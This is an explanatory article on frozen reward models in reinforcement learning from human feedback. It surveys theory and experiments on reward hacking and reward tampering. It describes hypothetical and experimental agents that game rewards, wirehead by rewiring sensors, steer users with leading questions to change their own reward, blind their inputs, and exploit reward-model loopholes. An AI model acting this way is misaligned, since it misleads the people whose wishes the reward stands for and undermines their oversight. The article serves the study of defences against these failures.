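# Frozen reward models: protection from manipulation and loss of accuracy under distribution shift

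## The 2016 proposal to learn the reward before the agent acts

A frozen reward model is a model that scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour during training and does not change until training ends. Developers use reward models because many of the things they want from an AI system are easy to recognise but very hard to write as a formula. They collect people's judgements of good and bad behaviour, fit a model to those judgements, and then train the system to raise the model's score. For chatbots, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

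A frozen reward model learns nothing during training, so the system being trained cannot change the standard it has to meet. But the model also keeps whatever mistakes it had at the start, and those mistakes can matter more as the system's behaviour moves away from the examples that people judged. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested fixing the reward in advance, with a one-sentence warning, several years before RLHF became a common way to train chatbots.

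### Policy, reward and reward model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as driving forward or lowering a mop. The rule that picks the action is the robot's policy. In reinforcement learning, each step also yields a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designer intended.

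The reward therefore needs to be right, and hand-written rewards often aren't. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes may learn to shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a designer who notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. They call all of this reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns the reward as written but misses what the designer meant by it.

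A reward model replaces the hand-written rule with one learned from examples. For a chatbot, the observation is the user's prompt, the action is the reply, and the policy is the language model being trained. The reward model takes the prompt and reply together and returns a single number.

### Fitting scores to pairwise judgements

The usual way to fit a reward model does not ask people for scores at all. It asks which of two behaviours they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and found that in some tasks people could compare clips more easily than they could put a number on them. To turn such choices into scores they used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two behaviours. (For a clip,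 the score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its length.) The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives 3 to a clip of the robot wiping up spilled coffee and 2 to a clip of it spreading the coffee around. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Equal scores give an even split, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo chess ratings work the same way, with a difference of 1 on this scale corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

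Fitting uses the same formula to infer scores from choices. For each pair that a person has judged, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the person's actual choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. In the coffee example, it is 0.31 if the person preferred the wiping and 1.31 if the person preferred the spreading. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, and a surprising judgement has a larger effect on the scores than an expected one (by a factor of $0.73/0.27$, or about 2.7, in this case). If 100 people judge the same two clips and 73 choose the first, the penalty is smallest when the scores differ by almost exactly 1.

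Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fitted a chatbot's reward model with the same penalty in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. A model of probabilities suits such data because people disagree. The labellers who produced the training data differed from one another in more than a quarter of their comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference cannot exceed 95%, however large the difference in score.

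The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of its predictions. A score of 4 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a behaviour is good. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that replies written by their labellers had an average score of zero.

Another consequence of fitting scores to comparisons, and a more important one for a frozen model, is that the scores are constrained only for the kinds of behaviour that people compared. The model still returns a number for anything else. Suppose people judge clips of a clumsy policy early in training, and in all of those clips a floor that looks clean is clean. A model fitted to their judgements may give high scores to any bare floor. Later in training the robot starts sweeping dirt under the rug, which no judge ever saw, and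 the reward model scores it as good cleaning. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this shift by itself, because it changes the policy's behaviour in whatever direction raises the score.

### The text of the proposal

Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, describing it as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and the paper accordingly divides the subject into five research problems, including reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking and ten possible remedies, which they call preliminary. They describe the eighth remedy, reward pretraining,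 in three sentences.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposes training a fixed reward function ahead of time as a possible defence where an agent can influence its own reward function. The training would use supervised learning, which fits a model to examples labelled with the right answers, and would be "divorced from interaction with the environment". The paper gives two examples of such influence, "feedback or environmental embedding", both of which are on its list of sources of reward hacking.

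"Feedback" here probably refers to what Amodei and colleagues call feedback loops, in which part of the objective reinforces itself, rather than to human feedback as in RLHF. Their example is an algorithm that places advertisements, uses clicks to measure which ones are useful, and shows the popular ones in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which lead to larger type, so an advertisement that has brief early luck can become permanently dominant. A reward function fitted to clicks from before the algorithm made any choices would break the loop, because clicks caused by the algorithm would never be used to fit it.

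Environmental embedding is a broader threat that arises because a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward. An agent that can act widely enough could tamper with that device. For example, an agent that plays a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts the score. Amodei and colleagues also include people under this heading, because an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm a human who helps determine its reward. Pretraining the reward would remove this incentive to the extent that it comes from future judgements, since the judges would have finished before the agent acts. It does less to protect the sensors and computers that remain within the agent's reach.

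The second sentence describes two ways to learn the reward. One uses pairs of states and rewards. For the cleaning robot, people would describe or photograph the office in many conditions, assign each a numerical reward, and fit a function that predicts it. The difficulty is that somebody has to be able to supply the numbers.

The other way starts from trajectories, which are records of behaviour over time, and uses inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, given film of a good cleaner at work, the task is to find a reward that would make that work the best thing to do. Many rewards always fit. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, and a cleaner who mops every evening might value a clean floor or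 a wet one. Ng and Russell use heuristics to pick, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The chosen reward may still be wrong, and a reward function frozen at that point gets no later evidence about whether the cleaner values a clean floor or a wet one.

The more recent of the two works that Amodei and colleagues cite for this route sits awkwardly with their own condition. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, learn a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) from human demonstrations. They assume that a demonstrator produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

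$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(\tau)}$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the trajectory's cost and $Z$ adds up $e^{-c(\tau)}$ over every trajectory there could be. Nobody can compute that sum for a real robot arm, so they estimate it from samples, and the most useful samples come from regions where the current cost is low. To get them, the method runs the robot under its current controller, adds the new trajectories to the pool, updates the cost on the whole pool, improves the controller against the updated cost, and starts again. The reward and the policy grow up together. That is close to the opposite of a process divorced from interaction.

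One could run the whole procedure once and freeze the resulting cost, but Finn and colleagues note that for some tasks a few demonstrations won't give a good cost function over the whole range of situations. Their method still helps with those tasks because one can keep the learned policy. The cited work therefore shows that a neural network can learn a reward from trajectories, but it gives little support to the idea that such a reward, learned in isolation, would be good enough to train a new policy.

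Neither route mentions pairwise comparisons. A reward model that developers fit to a fixed stock of comparisons and then freeze is recognisably the same idea, though the match is loose, since the replies that people compare usually come from an earlier version of the policy itself. (The word "pretraining" is also a trap. Preference-model pretraining, a later practice in which developers first train a reward model on large public datasets of preferences, is a different thing.)

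### The caveat, and what it leaves out

In the third sentence, Amodei and colleagues warn that fixing the reward gives up the ability to keep learning it after pretraining, which "may create other vulnerabilities". They do not say what these vulnerabilities are, how they would arise or how serious they might be, so this passage does not clearly predict that a frozen reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes.

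A later section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats distribution shift as a separate research problem. It considers a model that learns from one distribution, $p_0$, and is used on another, $p^*$, with plenty of labelled data from the first and little or none from the second. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly. The paper is more concerned with the second requirement, because models tend to be confident in their errors. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. The paper adds that a safety check that relies on a learned model can fail silently on unfamiliar data. A learned reward can fail in the same way, but the paper does not make that connection.

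"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses a remedy for distribution shift whose limits matter for a reward model trained in advance. If people's judgement of any given behaviour stays the same and only the mix of behaviours changes, a developer can correct for the shift by giving each training example $x$ a weight of $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. A behaviour that is 100 times as common under the new policy as it was among the judged clips then counts 100 times as much. But the estimates become very unstable unless the two distributions are close, and reweighting cannot correct for a behaviour that appeared in no judged clip, such as sweeping dirt under the rug.

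"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes two sources of reward hacking that pretraining does not prevent. Under "abstract rewards", it notes that a learned reward function with many inputs may have absurdly high values in some direction, which an agent could find and exploit. Under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, it describes correlations that hold in ordinary conditions but break under strong optimisation, as in the bleach example. Even if the agent cannot influence the reward function, the function can still be wrong in ways that the agent can exploit.

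The first remedy on the same list, "Adversarial Reward Functions", contains the strongest objection to a fixed reward. Amodei and colleagues observe that in a typical setup the reward function is only "a static object" that cannot react when a possibly powerful agent tries to exploit it. They suggest making the reward function an agent too. It could explore the environment for situations that the first agent rates highly and that a human would rate low, much as generative adversarial networks improve by having one neural network detect another's fakes. The reward-checking agent would have to be the more powerful of the two, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they do not define.

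"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes this complaint about static rewards in general. Its entry on pretraining doesn't mention the complaint, but it applies fully there because pretraining guarantees that the reward will remain static. The paper describes a third arrangement in its discussion of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when careful human evaluation is too expensive to use at every step. It suggests training a model to predict the reward and letting the agent ask for new labels during training, wherever a label would improve the model most. This design lets the reward model keep learning, but it also lets the agent's behaviour influence its future reward again.

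Amodei and colleagues do not rank these options or test them experimentally. For reward hacking, they propose experiments with "delusion boxes", environments in which an agent can distort its own perceptions to make the reward look high. None of these experiments would compare a fixed reward with one that is still being learned.

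## Which kinds of manipulation a frozen reward prevents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists ways for an agent to influence its own reward but does not work out when doing so would benefit the agent. A small body of theory, mostly from 2011 to 2021, addresses that question for idealised agents that can predict the results of their actions and pick whichever action scores best. No real system is like that, but the calculations show what a capable enough agent could gain by influencing its reward.

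### Why steering can pay

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to agents that only maximise a reward signal, because that goal does not match human goals. He proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function (a score for whole outcomes) is the right one. The agent gives each candidate a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. To value an action $a$, it goes through every history $h$ that might follow and computes

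$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to that history, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability the agent will give to the utility function $U$ after that history. An action can therefore raise the total by leading to an outcome that the likely utility functions score highly, or by leading to a history after which the agent considers an easily satisfied utility function likely.

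Suppose a user is equally likely to want an assistant to do task A, which would be worth 1 to them, or task B, which would be worth 0.4. The wrong task is worth nothing. The assistant learns its reward by asking the user which task they want and taking the answer at face value. If it asks neutrally and does what the user says, its expected reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. But if it phrases the question so that the user always says A, it does A and its learned reward is 1 every time. The user originally wanted A only half the time, so the result is worth 0.5 to them on average.

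Now suppose that the developer freezes the reward at A before the assistant meets the user.

| What the assistant does | Score on its reward | Value by the user's original wish |
|---|---|---|
| Asks neutrally, then does the task the user names | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Steers the user to say A, then does A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does A under a reward frozen at A | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Freezing the reward removes the assistant's incentive to steer users, since nothing they say can change the score. But the assistant now does A for everyone, even though half of them wanted B. The frozen reward yields exactly as much as steering did, which is 0.2 less than asking honestly.

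Freezing also makes mistakes easier to detect, which the table doesn't show. A user who wanted B but got A under the frozen reward still wants B and can complain, so a developer who looks for the mistake can find it. If the user had been steered into wanting A, the record would show only that they asked for A and got it.

Steering benefits the assistant because it takes answers at face value. If it knew that its leading question always produces the answer A, it would learn nothing from that answer and would stay at even odds. According to *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dewey made the general point that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function if its probabilities over utility functions are well behaved. The post expresses less confidence about an agent built from a starting utility function and some updating rules, which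 can develop in surprising directions. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which such steering is a problem for some types of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that corrupts the evidence directly by wireheading, which means taking over the sensor that reports the reward. A chess-playing agent considers two utility functions. Both give 0 to a neutral position, but the correct one gives −1 to losing and the other gives +1. The agent thinks the correct one is twice as likely. It can lose on purpose and rewire its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the incorrect function allows a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for playing on towards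 the neutral position.

Their remedy lets the agent take only actions for which two predictions about any future state agree. One is the reward it will observe there, and the other is the reward implied by its current beliefs about the true utility function. With the rewired sensor, the agent predicts an observed reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule excludes the plan. Losing without the rewiring has an expected value of $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent tries to win. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy model with 20 states and 10 utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always moved to a state with a corrupted sensor and collected the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the actions permitted to the restricted agent led only to states with an uncorrupted sensor.

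Everitt and Hutter considered something close to a frozen reward, an agent that maximises expected utility under fixed beliefs about the utility function. This agent has no motive to wirehead, but, as they observe, it never learns any values either. If the designer instead lets the beliefs change between steps, and the agent maximises utility at each step under its current beliefs, it has a reason to avoid learning, because learning could stop its later actions from serving its present goal.

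### Four routes to an undeserved reward

The chess agent corrupts a sensor, while the assistant in the two-task example influences a person. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) sort such cases by the part of the reward process that the agent exploits. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and the user wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area.

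An agent can alter the feedback from which its reward model learns. In one version of the grid, the agent can visit an expert, who reports truthfully what the user wants, or a fool, who is happy with anything. An agent that takes feedback at face value will usually do better by asking the fool and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and Hutter also give more concrete cases, most of them hypothetical. In one, a robot asks its owner a loaded question about rocks. In another, a city's AI system learns from votes on a website, discovers that it can vote, and approves all its own actions. The case they mark as possibly real is a social network that wears down its users' judgement until they like what it shows them. In that case the users' wishes change along with their clicks, so it matters that the table above uses the original wish.

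An agent can also alter the reward's code or parameters. In one grid environment, two tiles hold the rewards for collecting a rock and a diamond, and stepping on a tile switches its reward between −1 and +1. A standard agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting every rock and diamond.

An agent that can't change its reward function can still alter the function's inputs. If the input is only a view of the nine tiles around the agent, the agent can cover that view with pictures of diamonds, walk to the goal area, and collect reward for diamonds that aren't there. The pictures also block the agent's own view, so it does best to memorise the route before covering it.

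Finally, an agent can exploit errors in the reward without interfering with the reward process, as the cleaning robot does when it pours bleach down the drain. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming and use "tampering" only for the other three kinds.

### Why freezing closes only one route

Everitt and Hutter analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams. Round nodes represent events, square nodes the agent's decisions and diamond-shaped nodes its rewards, and arrows show what influences what. The agent can have a motive to interfere with a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that quantity to a reward. Otherwise, it either cannot affect the quantity or has no reason to.

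One exception is a quantity that affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions. It matters to the agent only as information, so the agent can gain only by making it more informative. For example, a robot has no incentive to falsify a map that only it will use.

When a reward model keeps learning from the user while the policy trains, the diagram contains the chain

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{state} \rightarrow \text{feedback} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

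and no later decision stands between feedback and reward. This is the motive to alter feedback. Freezing the reward model removes the chain, because no arrow can run from an action back to an earlier judgement. The motive to stop people from giving feedback disappears with it.

Freezing the reward model leaves the other causal paths from the agent's actions to its reward in place. If the agent can reach the computer that stores the frozen parameters, or the camera or log that the reward model reads, it can still affect its reward through them. It can also exploit the reward model's errors through the states its actions produce. Honest work earns reward through this same path, so designers can't remove it without also removing the agent's reason to do the task.

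Each kind of manipulation that freezing does not prevent needs its own defence. A designer can isolate or encrypt the reward's code to stop an agent from altering it, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect such barriers to hold against increasingly capable agents. They prefer to remove the agent's motive to alter the code, using an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-rewriting programs. The agent scores each possible future it imagines with its current reward function, rather than the function that would be in place by then. An agent that currently values only diamonds therefore gets no extra credit for a future in which a rewritten function also values rocks.

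This works only if the agent consults the actual reward function. Many agents instead learn to predict the rewards they will observe. If such an agent steps on the special tiles by accident a few times, it may correctly learn that doing so brings high reward. An agent can also regain a motive to change its reward function if other parties can see it, because the change might convince them that the agent will cooperate.

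To deal with altered inputs, Everitt and Hutter take up Bill Hibbard's (2012) proposal that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on the camera image. Putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera then makes the agent worse informed, but doesn't make it believe there are more diamonds. But people may not be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and the way it represents the world can change as it learns. Everitt and Hutter suggest continuing to train the reward model alongside the agent, which is impossible if the reward model is frozen.

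Errors in the reward raise the same conflict. Everitt and Hutter suggest a promising remedy, which is to let the user keep giving feedback and mark down strategies that score high but have little value. This again means unfreezing the reward model, which lets the agent's actions influence its reward through feedback. Freezing therefore removes the agent's motive to alter feedback, but it also removes the main means of correcting errors. Whether freezing is worthwhile depends on how many exploitable errors the model has, which later experiments measured.

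All of this describes incentives, not observed behaviour. Everitt and Hutter chose incentives because they indicate what agents would do in the limit of increasing capability, and they acknowledge that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. A chatbot in training that can only output text cannot edit the parameters of a reward model on a machine it cannot reach. The lack of access already protects those parameters, so freezing them adds no protection.

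### Letting the reward learn without a motive to steer

Everitt and Hutter describe three designs meant to let the reward model keep learning while removing the agent's motive to alter feedback. Each gives the agent a different way to evaluate its plans.

In the simplest design, the agent plans with its current reward model, as if future feedback would never change it. The reward is in effect frozen within each plan, but when feedback arrives, the model changes and the agent makes a new plan. This agent is called TI-unaware (TI-ignoring in a revised version of the paper), where TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that the agent may pursue one goal today and another tomorrow.

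The agent must assume that feedback won't change its reward. If it plans with its current reward but foresees changes to that reward, it has a reason to prevent them. Everitt and Hutter imagine a grid in which an expert and a fool both chase the agent to give it their opinions, and an agent that foresees the changes runs from both.

A small numerical example shows how a standard agent and a TI-unaware agent differ. The user wants diamonds, the expert has already said so, and the agent has two actions left. Trying to collect a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and trying to collect a rock always succeeds. Trying for diamonds twice has an expected reward of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. The agent could instead visit the fool, who says "rock", and then collect a rock. The standard agent's reward model follows the latest feedback and gives this plan a reward of 1, so the agent visits the fool. The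 TI-unaware agent evaluates the same plan using the expert's answer, which gives it a reward of 0, so the agent tries for diamonds.

A reward frozen after the expert spoke would lead to the same choice, and freezing does no harm here because the expert was right. The frozen reward in the two-task example did badly because the developer fixed it before anyone asked the user.

The TI-unaware agent has a weakness there too. It starts out undecided between A and B, so A is worth 0.5 to it and B is worth 0.2. Since it plans as if the answer would change nothing, it sees no benefit in asking, so it does A and delivers 0.5 unless the user speaks up first. It also doesn't protect the user's ability to speak up. Everitt and Hutter warn that it may remove that ability by accident, so the reward model must always be accurate enough to score such plans as bad.

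A more ambitious design, uninfluenceable reward modelling, makes the reward depend directly on what the user really wants. The agent never observes this, and it treats feedback only as evidence. A consistent Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. If $\theta$ is some possible set of preferences, then under any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\theta \mid \text{evidence}) \mid \pi\big] = P(\theta)$$

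In the two-task example, this agent accounts for the fact that a leading question produces the answer A whatever the user wants. It therefore assigns a value of 0.5 to steering and 0.7 to asking neutrally. It asks neutrally and recovers the 0.2 that the frozen reward loses.

However, the designer has to tell the agent how feedback depends on preferences in every situation, including those where the agent has manipulated the user. The agent can't learn this from data because it never observes the true preferences. If the designer wrongly specifies that answers to leading questions are as reliable as any others, the assistant assigns steering and asking the same value, 0.7, and has no reason to avoid steering. Everitt and Hutter describe the same problem in their grid example, where an agent that treats the fool as equally credible as the expert may ask both and average their answers.

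Counterfactual reward modelling tries to avoid part of that difficulty. The agent predicts what feedback the user would have given if a fixed and safe policy had been acting, and fits its reward to that hypothetical feedback. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the half where the expert stands, so the hypothetical feedback comes from the expert, even if the agent actually visits the fool. Nobody has tampered with this feedback, so the reward model can use it without correction. But the agent needs a good enough causal model of the world to predict what would have happened, and this could take a lot of computation.

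### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into two tests for a way of learning rewards. They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities as weights produces a single function, $e_\rho(h)$. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ in a history onwards, the expected result

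$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where $\xi$ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. In other words, nothing the agent does can shift the average reward function that it expects to end up with. The two-task assistant fails the test. If it asks neutrally it expects an even mixture of the rewards for A and B, and if it steers it expects the reward for A alone.

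Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. There must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given only the environment $\mu$, such that for every history

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The facts about the environment settle what the reward should be, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, asking either of them only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable.

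If all four combinations of answers are instead equally likely, the odds of "banker" and "doctor" are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines with certainty whether banking or medicine is right. No fact about the environment can make both answers true, so the process is influenceable.

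Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect its choice of actions to push evidence about fixed facts in a particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history. The environments produce the same observations with the same probabilities as before, so the best behaviour is also the same.

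The converse holds only for averages, so it is weaker than it may sound. For the child with four equally likely combinations, when both parents favour banking, the matching uninfluenceable process sets the right reward to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, a lesson nobody would have chosen. Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong in practice. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that exchanges the two rewards but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will use the switch because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

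They also trained simple agents on a grid version of the career example, with a penalty of 0.1 per move, and compared them with agents that used the counterfactual method, which took the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking either of them, stayed undecided and headed for the money. This earned 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward. When all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. This earned 5.2 by its own estimate but an average of only 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. The agents behaved as the theory predicts, though the grids had just twelve squares and the experimenters had written the learning rule by hand.

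A frozen reward is trivially both unriggable and uninfluenceable. If the process gives probability 1 to the same function $R_0$ after every history, the expected result is $R_0$ under every policy, so the process is unriggable. To show that it is uninfluenceable, let $\eta$ give probability 1 to $R_0$ in every environment. The sum above is then 1 for every history, as the definition requires. In an informal version from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that must maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal, but an agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself.

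A frozen reward can pass both tests and still be wrong. In the two-task example, rewards frozen at A and at B both pass, but the first delivers 0.5 and the second 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, and that an unriggable one requires people to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. The value of a frozen reward therefore depends on what the developer learned before freezing it. If the developer asks each user neutrally beforehand and freezes the reward at a correct answer, the assistant delivers the full 0.7 and has no motive to steer. If the developer identifies the right task only with probability $q$, whichever task it is, the assistant delivers $0.7q$, which beats doing A for everybody only when $q$ is above about 71%.

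## The first tests, in games and simulated robots

The first experiments on frozen rewards came a year after the 2016 proposal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, trained agents from comparisons of short clips, and ran a small test in which all the comparisons came from the start of training. Christiano and Amodei had also worked on the 2016 paper.

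### A reward learned from early behaviour

The full method runs three processes asynchronously. One trains the policy on the predicted reward, another sends pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour to a judge, and the third refits the reward model to the judgements. The reward therefore changes while the policy trains on it.

The judges label clips most often at the start, when the reward model is untrained. They label less often as training continues, but they never stop. In Atari games, the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, because old labels would otherwise far outnumber new ones and the reward would be slow to reflect changes in the policy's behaviour.

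Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games and on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task has a true reward, which they hid from the agent and used to check the result. A program can also use the true reward to produce synthetic labels, by choosing whichever clip earned more. With 700 labels per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

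They then removed parts of the method one at a time. One variant received all its labels at the start of training, which amounts to freezing the reward model before the policy has learned much. On the robot tasks, each variant had 700 synthetic labels and five runs. On Atari, each had three runs and 5,500 synthetic labels, except the variant with only early labels, which had 5,000. The amount of feedback was therefore almost the same, and the main difference was its timing.

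The variant with only early labels did badly. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to changes in the mix of situations the policy encounters as it learns. A reward model fitted to the early mix captures only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, a table-tennis game, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. Agents trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

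This could happen because an untrained player misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so most of the informative comparisons are between a clip with a lost point and a clip without one. A reward model can fit these comparisons by giving −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. An endless rally then earns the maximum reward of 0. It also earns 0 under the true reward, but winning 21 points to none would earn 21.

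Christiano and colleagues concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically" (RL is reinforcement learning). That goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The test shows that a reward learned from an untrained policy's behavior works poorly for training a better policy, but a fixed reward might work well if the judges had also seen skilled play.

### A fully trained reward and a new agent

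A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze a reward model whose training data included skilled play. Their main aim was to train agents on nine Atari games by combining clip comparisons with an expert player's demonstrations. With the fullest schedule, each run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over 50 million agent steps. Each label compares two clips of 25 steps, so the judge saw at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

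For each game, they took the reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the reward model had already learned from clips collected throughout a successful run. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the training curves for these three games, which show one run each, the predicted reward rises dramatically while the game score collapses.

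Ibarz and colleagues attribute the collapse to loopholes in the reward, and in particular to its timing. A label says which of two 25-step clips was better overall, so it constrains the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip much more than the reward at any single step. Suppose the model gives the reward for picking up a key a few steps too early, as the character approaches it. In most clips the character goes on to take the key, so the sum comes out right. But an agent could walk up to the key, back away and approach again, collecting the reward each time without ever taking the key. (This example is an illustration, not one of the exploits they recorded.)

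The original agents could also find such loopholes, but they didn't keep exploiting them. Once an agent used a loophole often, it appeared in the clips sent for labelling, the judge marked it down, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

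The three games where the frozen reward failed also had some of the hardest rewards to learn. Ibarz and colleagues chose them because an agent has to explore a great deal before it scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the judge can only call them equal. Ibarz and colleagues report no comparable collapse in the other six games, so a frozen reward could train a new agent about as well as the old one in most of the games they tried.

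They also froze the reward model during online training, but only for 100,000 steps at a time, after which they added labels and retrained it. They did this 500 times per run. The comparison is therefore between a reward model frozen for 100,000 steps and one frozen for 50 million. In three games, freezing became harmful somewhere between those two durations, but the experiment doesn't show where.

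### Why a reward can train one agent and fail another

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of failure in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips, and the new agent that trains on the frozen reward model the relearner. The relearner can fail even when the sampler performs well. They argue that if the relearner fails, the method has learned a policy with the help of a reward function but hasn't really learned the reward function.

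Their main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is mostly for running fast. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000, collected in 50 rounds, and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of up to 8 million steps. For each setting they trained ten reward models, and then five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

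The mix of labelled clips may explain this. When the sampler trained for 8 million steps, it became good early in the labelling schedule, and most of the clips showed high-scoring behaviour. When it trained for only 1 million, the clips were spread much more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to relearners, which all start as beginners. This is distribution shift, as in the Pong test, except that the Pong policy moved beyond the behaviour that had been judged, while the new policy here starts well below it. A reward model frozen at the end of a successful run can have this problem even though its labels are recent.

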